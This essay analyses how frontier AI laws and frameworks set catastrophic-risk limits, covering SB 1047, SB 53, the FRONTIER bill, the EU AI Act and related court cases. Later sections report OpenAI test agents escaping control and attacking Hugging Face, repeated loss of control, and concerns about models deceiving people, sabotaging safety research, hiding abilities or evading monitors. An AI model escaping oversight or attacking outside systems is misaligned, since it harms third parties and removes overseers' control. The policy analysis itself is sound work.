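In the invented biological example from earlier, there are 0.2 attempts a year without AI and 1% of them succeed, which gives 0.002 successful attacks a year. If the regulator allows a model to add 0.001, the limit is 0.003. With the same number of attempts, the success rate can then rise to 1.5%, so the capability threshold would be a model that makes a whole attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed. But if the model also encouraged twice as many people to try, there would be 0.004 successful attacks a year, which is over the limit even if the model didn't improve anyone's chances.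 The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on a guess about how many people the model would tempt to try, which laboratory trials can't measure.

This is a good reason not to derive capability thresholds mechanically. The calculation is still useful, because it shows which assumption would have to be wrong for the threshold to be too lenient. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using the risk limit directly to trigger further scrutiny. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the developer would have to notify its board or the regulator, or pay for more tests. A statute could require this today, since a developer would lose some time and money over a mistaken estimate, but not a product.

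### What developers say they will tolerate

The law sets no limit, so the obvious place to look for one is in the developers' frameworks. In a study that first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and gave phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm commitments. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

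In the revised version, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, are even lower. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all others scored below 10%.

Meta did best because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but none for loss of control. Both companies described severity, but no company combined a severity with a probability, so a reader can't tell how likely a disaster would have to be before Meta or xAI held back a model.

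OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. In the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. This comes close to the reasoning that Koessler and colleagues warn about, in which each company excuses its own recklessness by pointing to the others'.

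The grades measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with a vague framework would score badly even if its internal practices were careful, and a company would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study. SaferAI, which conducted the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

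Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for omitting a probability that nobody can estimate well, which may seem unfair. But they also checked for things that don't need better science, such as whether a company had sought public input or outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Almost every company scored 0% on that.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER bill compares risks with benefits instead of setting a numerical limit. The House of Representatives text from July defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies this definition must consider the probability and magnitude of both. For very large developers, an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would apply it. Large developers would also have to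 identify their "risk thresholds", but the bill uses that term for tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability, so these wouldn't set how much risk may remain either.

The natural way to apply the definition is to multiply each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and its expected benefits are $200 billion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance of that loss were 19%.

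The bill doesn't specify how to value deaths. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety measures, a 1% chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of $130 billion. That would pass too if the benefits were $200 billion.

An assessor could avoid these results by giving extra weight to extreme losses, since the bill requires assessors to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't require them to multiply the two. Another assessor could multiply them and reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Each organisation would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so the department could insist on consistent ones, but the bill gives it little guidance on what they should be.

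The comparison also favours approval in ways the sponsors may not have intended. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get without a foundation model, but the comparison does not deduct benefits they could get from existing software. It counts all of a model's benefits but not ordinary harms, such as small frauds. The test also applies to each model separately. Five models that each had a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss could all pass, although the chance of at least one such loss would be 41% if the risks were independent.

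The definition's most serious flaw is that it compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose the developer in the first example could halve the risk by spending $50 million on better monitoring. That would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion, a thousand times the cost. But the model's benefits already outweigh its risk, so the definition doesn't require the monitoring. The British duty would, because it requires each further safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

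Failing the comparison would have fairly limited consequences. The penalties in the bill's verification section apply to breaches such as refusing the assessor access or not responding to its report, but not to the failure itself. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but that test doesn't mention benefits. A model could therefore fail the comparison and stay on sale with a bad report, or pass it and still be suspended.

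### An absolute cap, a balance, or both

Regulators should arguably consider a model's benefits when they cap its risk. A model that helps design vaccines or repair software might prevent more deaths than it causes, and a cap that ignored this could leave people worse off. Delaying a useful model also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. Caps can also be arbitrary. If risk estimates are uncertain by a factor of 100, a limit of 1 in 10,000 might permit a dangerous model and prohibit a safe one.

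But the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. In the first example, investors and customers might receive most of the $200 billion, while the trillion-dollar loss could fall on people who had never used the model. The developer probably couldn't pay for it. Expected values also average a disaster with other outcomes, which makes sense for an insurer with thousands of small policies but not for a society that might not recover from a single loss. Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators have estimated them from company revenue, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not capture benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Developers would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits in their own estimates.

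The disagreement is partly about when to weigh benefits against risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always influence where a regulator sets a limit, even if developers can't later cite them to justify exceeding it. The regulator can decide once, for frontier models as a class, how much risk their benefits justify. That seems much better than letting each developer reopen the question once it has a finished model to sell.

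A combined rule could follow the British structure:

> (1) The Under Secretary shall set limits on the catastrophic risk from each developer's frontier models, taking into account the benefits of frontier models as a class. (2) A developer whose estimated risk exceeds a limit shall notify the Under Secretary and obtain an independent review before release. (3) Below the limit, a developer shall adopt every further safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

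Paragraph (2) requires a review instead of banning the model, because the risk estimates aren't yet good enough to support a ban. If they improved, Congress could make the paragraph stricter. Paragraph (3) could bind developers immediately, because it tolerates large errors in the estimates. In the monitoring example, the true risk might be 0.1% instead of the estimated 10%, a hundred times lower. Halving that risk would still prevent an expected loss of $500 million at a cost of $50 million.

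## Do vague risk rationales survive legislators and courts?

California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier AI law by December 2026, so the best evidence of how judges would treat the wording of such a law comes from cases about benzene, a shotgun, antibiotics in animal feed and online platforms.

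### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
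- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The bill's definitions gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not explain when a risk becomes unreasonable. A developer whose worst plausible accident would kill 30 people couldn't have told from the text whether that accident counted. The last entry was a residual category like those discussed earlier. It might have covered the chlorine accident that SB 53 leaves out, but a developer had to apply it before release without knowing what to test for.

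Legislators tried to make the wording more exact. In June 2024 the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, a test of marginal risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of proposed amendments, that this test might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. It admitted that the exclusion didn't address online information written by another advanced model, and the final bill fixed this by limiting the exclusion to information available from sources other than a covered model.

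The final bill also required each developer's safety protocol to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to check. By August, much of the text was fairly precise, but the ban on release still depended on two undefined phrases.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage and never called it vague. He wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic functions of large systems, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a phrase he did not explain. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that he blocked the bill because its application and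 consequences were unclear, but he did not give that reason in the message.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had told the committee that it imposed "various vague and impractical" requirements with harsh penalties. Companies also warned about costs, and The Japan Times (2024) reported the industry's claim that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi didn't believe that Newsom thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough, and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation explained the veto more plausibly. That is a guess about motive, though a reasonable one.

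Better evidence comes from what Newsom signed exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Risk | "Unreasonable" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Scale of harm | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
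| Unlisted pathways | Covered if comparably grave | Not covered |
| Release of a risky model | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Ability to shut models down | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audits | Annual, from 2026 | Not required |

SB 53 still selects models by size, so Newsom's main stated objection to the vetoed bill can't have been decisive on its own. SB 53 also still uses only an adjective to specify how probable the harm must be, but it drops the vetoed bill's expensive duties. The cost of those duties and the companies' campaign against them therefore seem to explain the veto better than vagueness does. Cost and lobbying are hard to separate because much of the lobbying was about cost.

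Vagueness may still have mattered indirectly, because misjudging a vague term has worse consequences when the duty is heavier. A developer that misjudges "unreasonable risk" under a ban on release could lose a product worth billions of dollars, while one that misjudges "material" under SB 53 may have to revise a published document and pay a fine. SB 53 also has a casualty figure and no residual category, so the comparison doesn't rule out clearer drafting as a factor.

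### What the 2025 expert report answered

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025. They didn't endorse or oppose any bill, but several of their conclusions address Newsom's objections.

Newsom had asked for policy based on evidence and praised bills about "specific, known risks". Bommasani and colleagues reply that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also describe how quickly models had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's early-warning level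 for help with cyberattacks.

This evidence concerns capabilities and only partly establishes a trajectory of risk. The report lists AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence is growing but unclear. Some experts it cites think such dangers are decades away, while others think societal-scale harm could come within months. The report doesn't estimate the probability of any pathway or suggest what probability should trigger a duty.

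They describe alternatives to cost for deciding which models a law covers, such as a model's test results or its number of commercial users. These alternatives partly address Newsom's complaint about size, although SB 53 kept the compute threshold.

The report made its strongest case for disclosure. If the evidence is incomplete and companies hold much of it, the state has a good reason to make them publish it, even before anyone can show how dangerous the models are. Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research and left consumers and state governments less able to act. SB 53 relies on the same reasoning. An uncertain risk justified asking companies for information, but it would have been a weaker reason to keep their products off the market.

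### Benzene and the duty to find a risk

American courts have drawn a similar distinction. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but Justice Stevens (1980) wrote in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best".

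OSHA's general policy for carcinogens was to presume that no level of exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked the public whether a limit of 1 part per million was feasible, but not whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment in equipment and reduce the exposure of only 35,000 workers.

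The Supreme Court struck down the limit. The statute allowed standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces, and Stevens concluded that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing level. He didn't require a precise figure, but wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly too small, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. This left the agency to judge risks in the millionfold range between the two. He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientific thinking supported them.

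OSHA's policy closely resembles the rule recommended earlier for AI safeguards, under which duties apply when a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out". If a federal agency adopted that rule under a general power to reduce risk, a developer could cite the benzene case against it. The objection would be much weaker if Congress had written the rule into the statute, because the Court based its decision on what Congress had authorised.

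The FRONTIER bill's power to suspend AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" looks open to the same kind of legal challenge. If the commerce secretary suspended a model only because nobody had proved that models of its size were safe, the secretary would repeat OSHA's mistake. An order would be much easier to defend if the secretary had found that the model completed intrusions into realistic test networks, its safeguards failed in tests, and criminals already had access to it.

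### When courts accept "unreasonable risk"

OSHA adopted the benzene limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time based on estimates of how many workers would die of leukaemia at each level of exposure, and still enforces it. Employers could now challenge the agency's data or its method of extrapolation, whereas the earlier presumption that no level is safe had given them nothing specific to dispute. Giving reasons helps make such a rule legitimate because the people who bear its costs can check and contest those reasons.

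Broad terms are common in American safety law, and courts seldom object to the terms themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1981 cotton dust decision upheld an OSHA limit for textile mills, a year after the benzene case. This time OSHA had found a significant risk, and the justices did not require it to weigh costs against benefits. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Chief Justice Burger thought that an official who had properly considered the facts had wide discretion to decide which risks were significant.

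The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase later used in SB 1047. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban under that law. The court faulted the agency for failing to show that less burdensome measures would not work, but did not call the phrase too vague. An expert body can therefore make a broad term workable, but those who sue will target its reasoning.

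SB 1047 would have created an expert board, but the board's main regulatory job would have been to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. Developers, and eventually judges, would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable. SB 53 similarly leaves them to decide what risk is "material".

Duties to gather evidence need less justification than limits. The U.S. Department of Justice described a later dispute over cotton dust in cottonseed mills, where the labour secretary found too little evidence that lower exposure limits would reduce a significant risk. Medical experts still unanimously recommended check-ups for workers, partly to find out how large the risk was, and a federal appeals court let OSHA require them. Even in the benzene case, employers didn't contest the level that triggered regular monitoring, 0.5 parts per million. By analogy, a duty to test models or report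 incidents should be easier to defend than an order to withdraw a model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Judges can also strike down a law because people can't tell what it prohibits. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the defendant was a felon who had illegally possessed a gun. This crime usually carried at most ten years in prison, but at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That term covered burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified.

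Under the court's precedents, judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done with the shotgun, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, and decide how dangerous that was. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, some justices had pictured a violent chase, while others had pictured a householder shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The court held that uncertainty about how to estimate the risk, combined with uncertainty about how much risk was enough, made the clause unconstitutionally vague.

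It added that laws using terms such as "substantial risk" were generally safe, because judges apply them to what someone actually did. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) asked whether the instruction to imagine an ordinary case was the real problem.

SB 53 contains a version of both uncertainties. To decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", a developer has to imagine what attackers might do with its model, and the statute doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. But a court would examine a particular model, with test results and a record of what the developer knew. The court's task would be much more like judging a driver's speed on an icy road than imagining the typical burglary.

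The residual category in SB 1047 would have been more open to a vagueness challenge. Like the clause in Johnson, it put a general phrase after a list of rather different examples and left judges to work out what the examples had in common. The bill also did not define "mass casualties", one of those examples.

Even so, a developer would probably have struggled to overturn it, because the test is more lenient for economic regulation. In 1982, the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The justices reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the relevant law and may be able to ask officials what it means. They also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. Frontier developers employ plenty of lawyers, and SB 53's penalties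 are civil. But a developer could fairly reply that SB 53 offers no official procedure for getting a binding answer on what "material" means.

The argument about share prices described earlier can be dismissed without a lawsuit, because it fails under California law as well as under the federal bill. In a later analysis of the definition used in SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a provision that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage.

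### Vagueness in a law about speech

In Hoffman Estates, the justices also said that a stricter test applies when a law threatens free speech. This could matter more for SB 53 than for SB 1047, because SB 53's central duty is to publish. Bommasani and colleagues warn that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure if the duty isn't too burdensome and the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than highly subjective.

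In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges thought it probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to give opinions on a contested subject. An AI developer could make a similar argument against having to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. California would reply that the developer is describing hazards in its own product, not judging what other people write, and California's argument seems the better one.

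The disclosure duty is probably the part of the state laws most exposed to challenge, and vague wording makes it more so. Unless the law explains what "material" means, "the model poses no material catastrophic risk" is closer to an opinion than to a fact such as "the model completed 12 of 20 test intrusions." Legislators would make the duty more useful and easier to defend by specifying the tests and figures to disclose.

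### Who interprets the federal terms?

For 40 years, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive, and they still defer to many of its findings of fact.

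Congress can also authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details. The Supreme Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that can leave an agency this flexibility. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and explained its decision.

Under the FRONTIER bill, an official's revision of the compute threshold would be fairly safe in court, because the bill expressly assigns that task. The undefined term "cyber weapon" is riskier. The Commerce Department could spend a year writing a careful definition with security experts, and a judge could still prefer a different one. Congress could largely prevent this by adding "as the Under Secretary defines by regulation" and some guidance on what the definition must achieve. The same applies to "loss of control" and "single incident".

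Loper Bright doesn't bind California's courts when they interpret California law. They already treat an agency's interpretation as one source of help among several.

### Precaution in the European courts

EU institutions may act on less evidence than OSHA needed, but they must also give reasons. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer Animal Health, which made the drug, sued.

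The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that the institutions could act before scientists had fully demonstrated a risk, provided the available scientific data adequately supported the concern, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The Council could also depart from the committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The court separated the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about how much risk is acceptable, which it left to public authorities.

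This test matters more for the Commission's decisions under the AI Act than for the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. If it did so over loss of control, it could now cite the breach of Hugging Face and the results of later tests. An order based only on the possibility that a future model might copy itself around the world would be much weaker. The Commission would also need good reasons to reject advice from its scientific panel.

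The wording of Article 3(65) is more likely to be challenged on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know their obligations. A 2025 ruling suggests that such a challenge would be hard to win. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has extra duties to assess systemic risks. The online shop Zalando had about 83 million, but argued that only about 31 million should count because the rest had not seen goods from outside sellers. The EU's General Court let the Commission count all 83 million because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen those goods, and it rejected Zalando's argument about legal certainty. Two months later, the court rejected a challenge from Amazon and accepted that legislators could treat very large platforms as a source of systemic risk.

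The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations works similarly. The number is clear, and a provider can contest the result but has to produce the evidence. Article 3(65) has no equivalent number, so a designation based on "high-impact capabilities" alone would depend much more on the quality of the Commission's reasons.

In September 2025 the Commission lost two cases over the annual fees that platforms pay for their supervision. It had calculated the fees for Meta and TikTok partly from estimates of how many people used their services. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those individual decisions. The method was an essential part of the calculation, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the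 Commission could correct the mistake.

The AI Act may have a similar weakness. Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to set out methods for measuring training compute in a delegated act, but the Commission's detailed explanation of how to count operations is in its 2025 guidelines, which aren't binding. A provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 by the guidelines' method and 0.9 × 10^25 by its own could argue that the counting rule should have been in a delegated act. The parallel isn't exact, because Article 53(5) concerns the technical documentation that providers keep, and it permits a delegated act without clearly requiring one. Still, adopting one would be a simple precaution. The same reasoning applies to the Code of Practice. The Commission can treat the Code as evidence of good practice, but it would have a weak case if it fined a company that hadn't signed for breaking a rule found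 only there.

### Why there are no rulings yet

Companies have had few occasions to sue. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish documents that many already published voluntarily, and the New York and Illinois laws don't apply until 2027. The European Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A provider that disputes a designation has about two months to bring a case, and the EU's General Court often takes around two years to decide one.

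The closest American case concerns AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged it in December 2025, arguing among other things that it compels speech and is too vague. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order emphasised interstate commerce and conflict with federal law, and a state could lose on either ground even if it had defined the risk precisely.

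## Can a regulator enforce a duty whose risk is loosely defined?

Regulators can fairly easily prove that a company failed to publish a document, ignored a request for information or made a false statement. Proving that it took too much risk is harder, especially if the law doesn't specify how much is too much. The difficulty also depends on how the duty is written. Under SB 53, the regulator can show that a developer broke its own published framework. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the regulator has to show that a provider failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Under the federal FRONTIER bill, an official who wanted to stop a model would have to find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

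### When a developer breaks its own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Penalties also apply to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). To punish a breach of a framework, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required and that the developer didn't do it. If the framework is clear, this avoids the hardest question, which is whether the model was dangerous.

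The first public dispute began a few weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had put the model in its "High" category for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards for a model in that category against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

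OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

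To win a case on these facts, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI had misread its framework, or that the model did have long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But in a civil case the state would normally have to prove that a violation was more likely than not, so the lack of a good test would help OpenAI. Under the rule recommended earlier, safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out a capability, so the lack of a good test would have counted against OpenAI.

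To decide what the framework meant, a judge could look at the text in force on the release date and at internal messages showing how staff understood it before anyone complained. A safety report published on the day of release is weaker evidence, because the company wrote it when it already wanted to release the model. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI's clarification was really an amendment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

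SB 53 gives developers a reason to write ambiguous frameworks, because a judge deciding whether to impose a penalty may give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. In contract law, by contrast, judges often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. Legislators could provide that an ambiguous commitment requires a safeguard if it can reasonably be read that way. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, although some might respond by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, already considers SB 53's floor very low, because companies can choose their own plan and change it as needed.

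Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no public action on the complaint.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies". But neither of the older laws has SB 53's minimums for casualties or damage.

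In part of the case, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its tests, then missed signs that agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. A court can compare those promises with monitoring logs and staff rotas without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

The nuisance claim is looser. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Weighing harm against social value is about as open-ended as the federal bill's comparison of benefits and risks, but the court would be applying it to something that has already happened, so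 the argument is much less speculative.

California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot". That statement would make it hard to call a second attack unforeseeable. Using a company's warnings against it is fair to the public, but it may lead companies to warn less. A law could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to report hazards.

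The state has asked for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. The state's requests that the court order OpenAI to change its testing practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct probably matter more than the penalty.

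OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these claims, but if Bonta's is true, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to find out how many incidents there had been.

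Private groups can't sue under SB 53 for a developer's failure to comply with its safety duties. Four have instead sued under the Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Unlike Attorney General Rob Bonta, private plaintiffs under that law have to show that they lost money or property. That may be difficult if their main complaint is about a disaster that hasn't happened.

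OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That duty would be easier to enforce than a general duty to manage catastrophic risk, because an investigator could check whether the monitoring existed, whether it covered test runs, and what it recorded.

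### What the Commission has to prove under Article 55

The duties in Article 55 apply regardless of what a provider promised. To fine a provider for breaching them, the European Commission has to establish that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to meet a duty, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

Proving that a provider failed to assess a risk takes very different evidence from proving that it failed to mitigate one. If a provider has no assessment of cyberattacks on file, the Commission can prove the failure with little more than a document request. If the provider did assess the risk and judged its safeguards sufficient, the Commission has to show that they weren't, and the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

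When a risk is loosely defined, the Commission can use the tiers that providers set for themselves under the Code of Practice, if they signed it. In the hospital example, a provider set its lower tier at one successful test intrusion in 20 attempts. Suppose its next model succeeds once in 12 attempts and the provider releases it without the safeguards for that tier. The Commission could cite the provider's own tiers as evidence that its mitigation was inadequate. If the provider had no tiers, the Commission would first have to argue that one success in 12 is dangerous.

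Breaches of procedure are easier to prove. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer, far more than it could be fined in California for violating its safety framework.

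The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday, though the office may have sent the requests in batches.

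One set of requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

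In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions for a regulator that may later need to prove negligence, because a company that changed nothing after a serious incident could hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem.

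The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a finding of breach or a fine under these rules by early December, but four months is a short time for such an investigation. If a provider's answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model, then require changes or restrict the model's sale. After an evaluation, it can request mitigation measures if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard is more workable than proof of a likely disaster because evaluators could meet it with test results.

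The main practical problem is checking what companies report. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but one adviser can't replace a team of evaluators able to test several frontier models at once.

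### Does the AI Act cover models that nobody outside the company can use?

The models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental. A provider in OpenAI's position could argue that the Commission has no power over such models, however dangerous they are.

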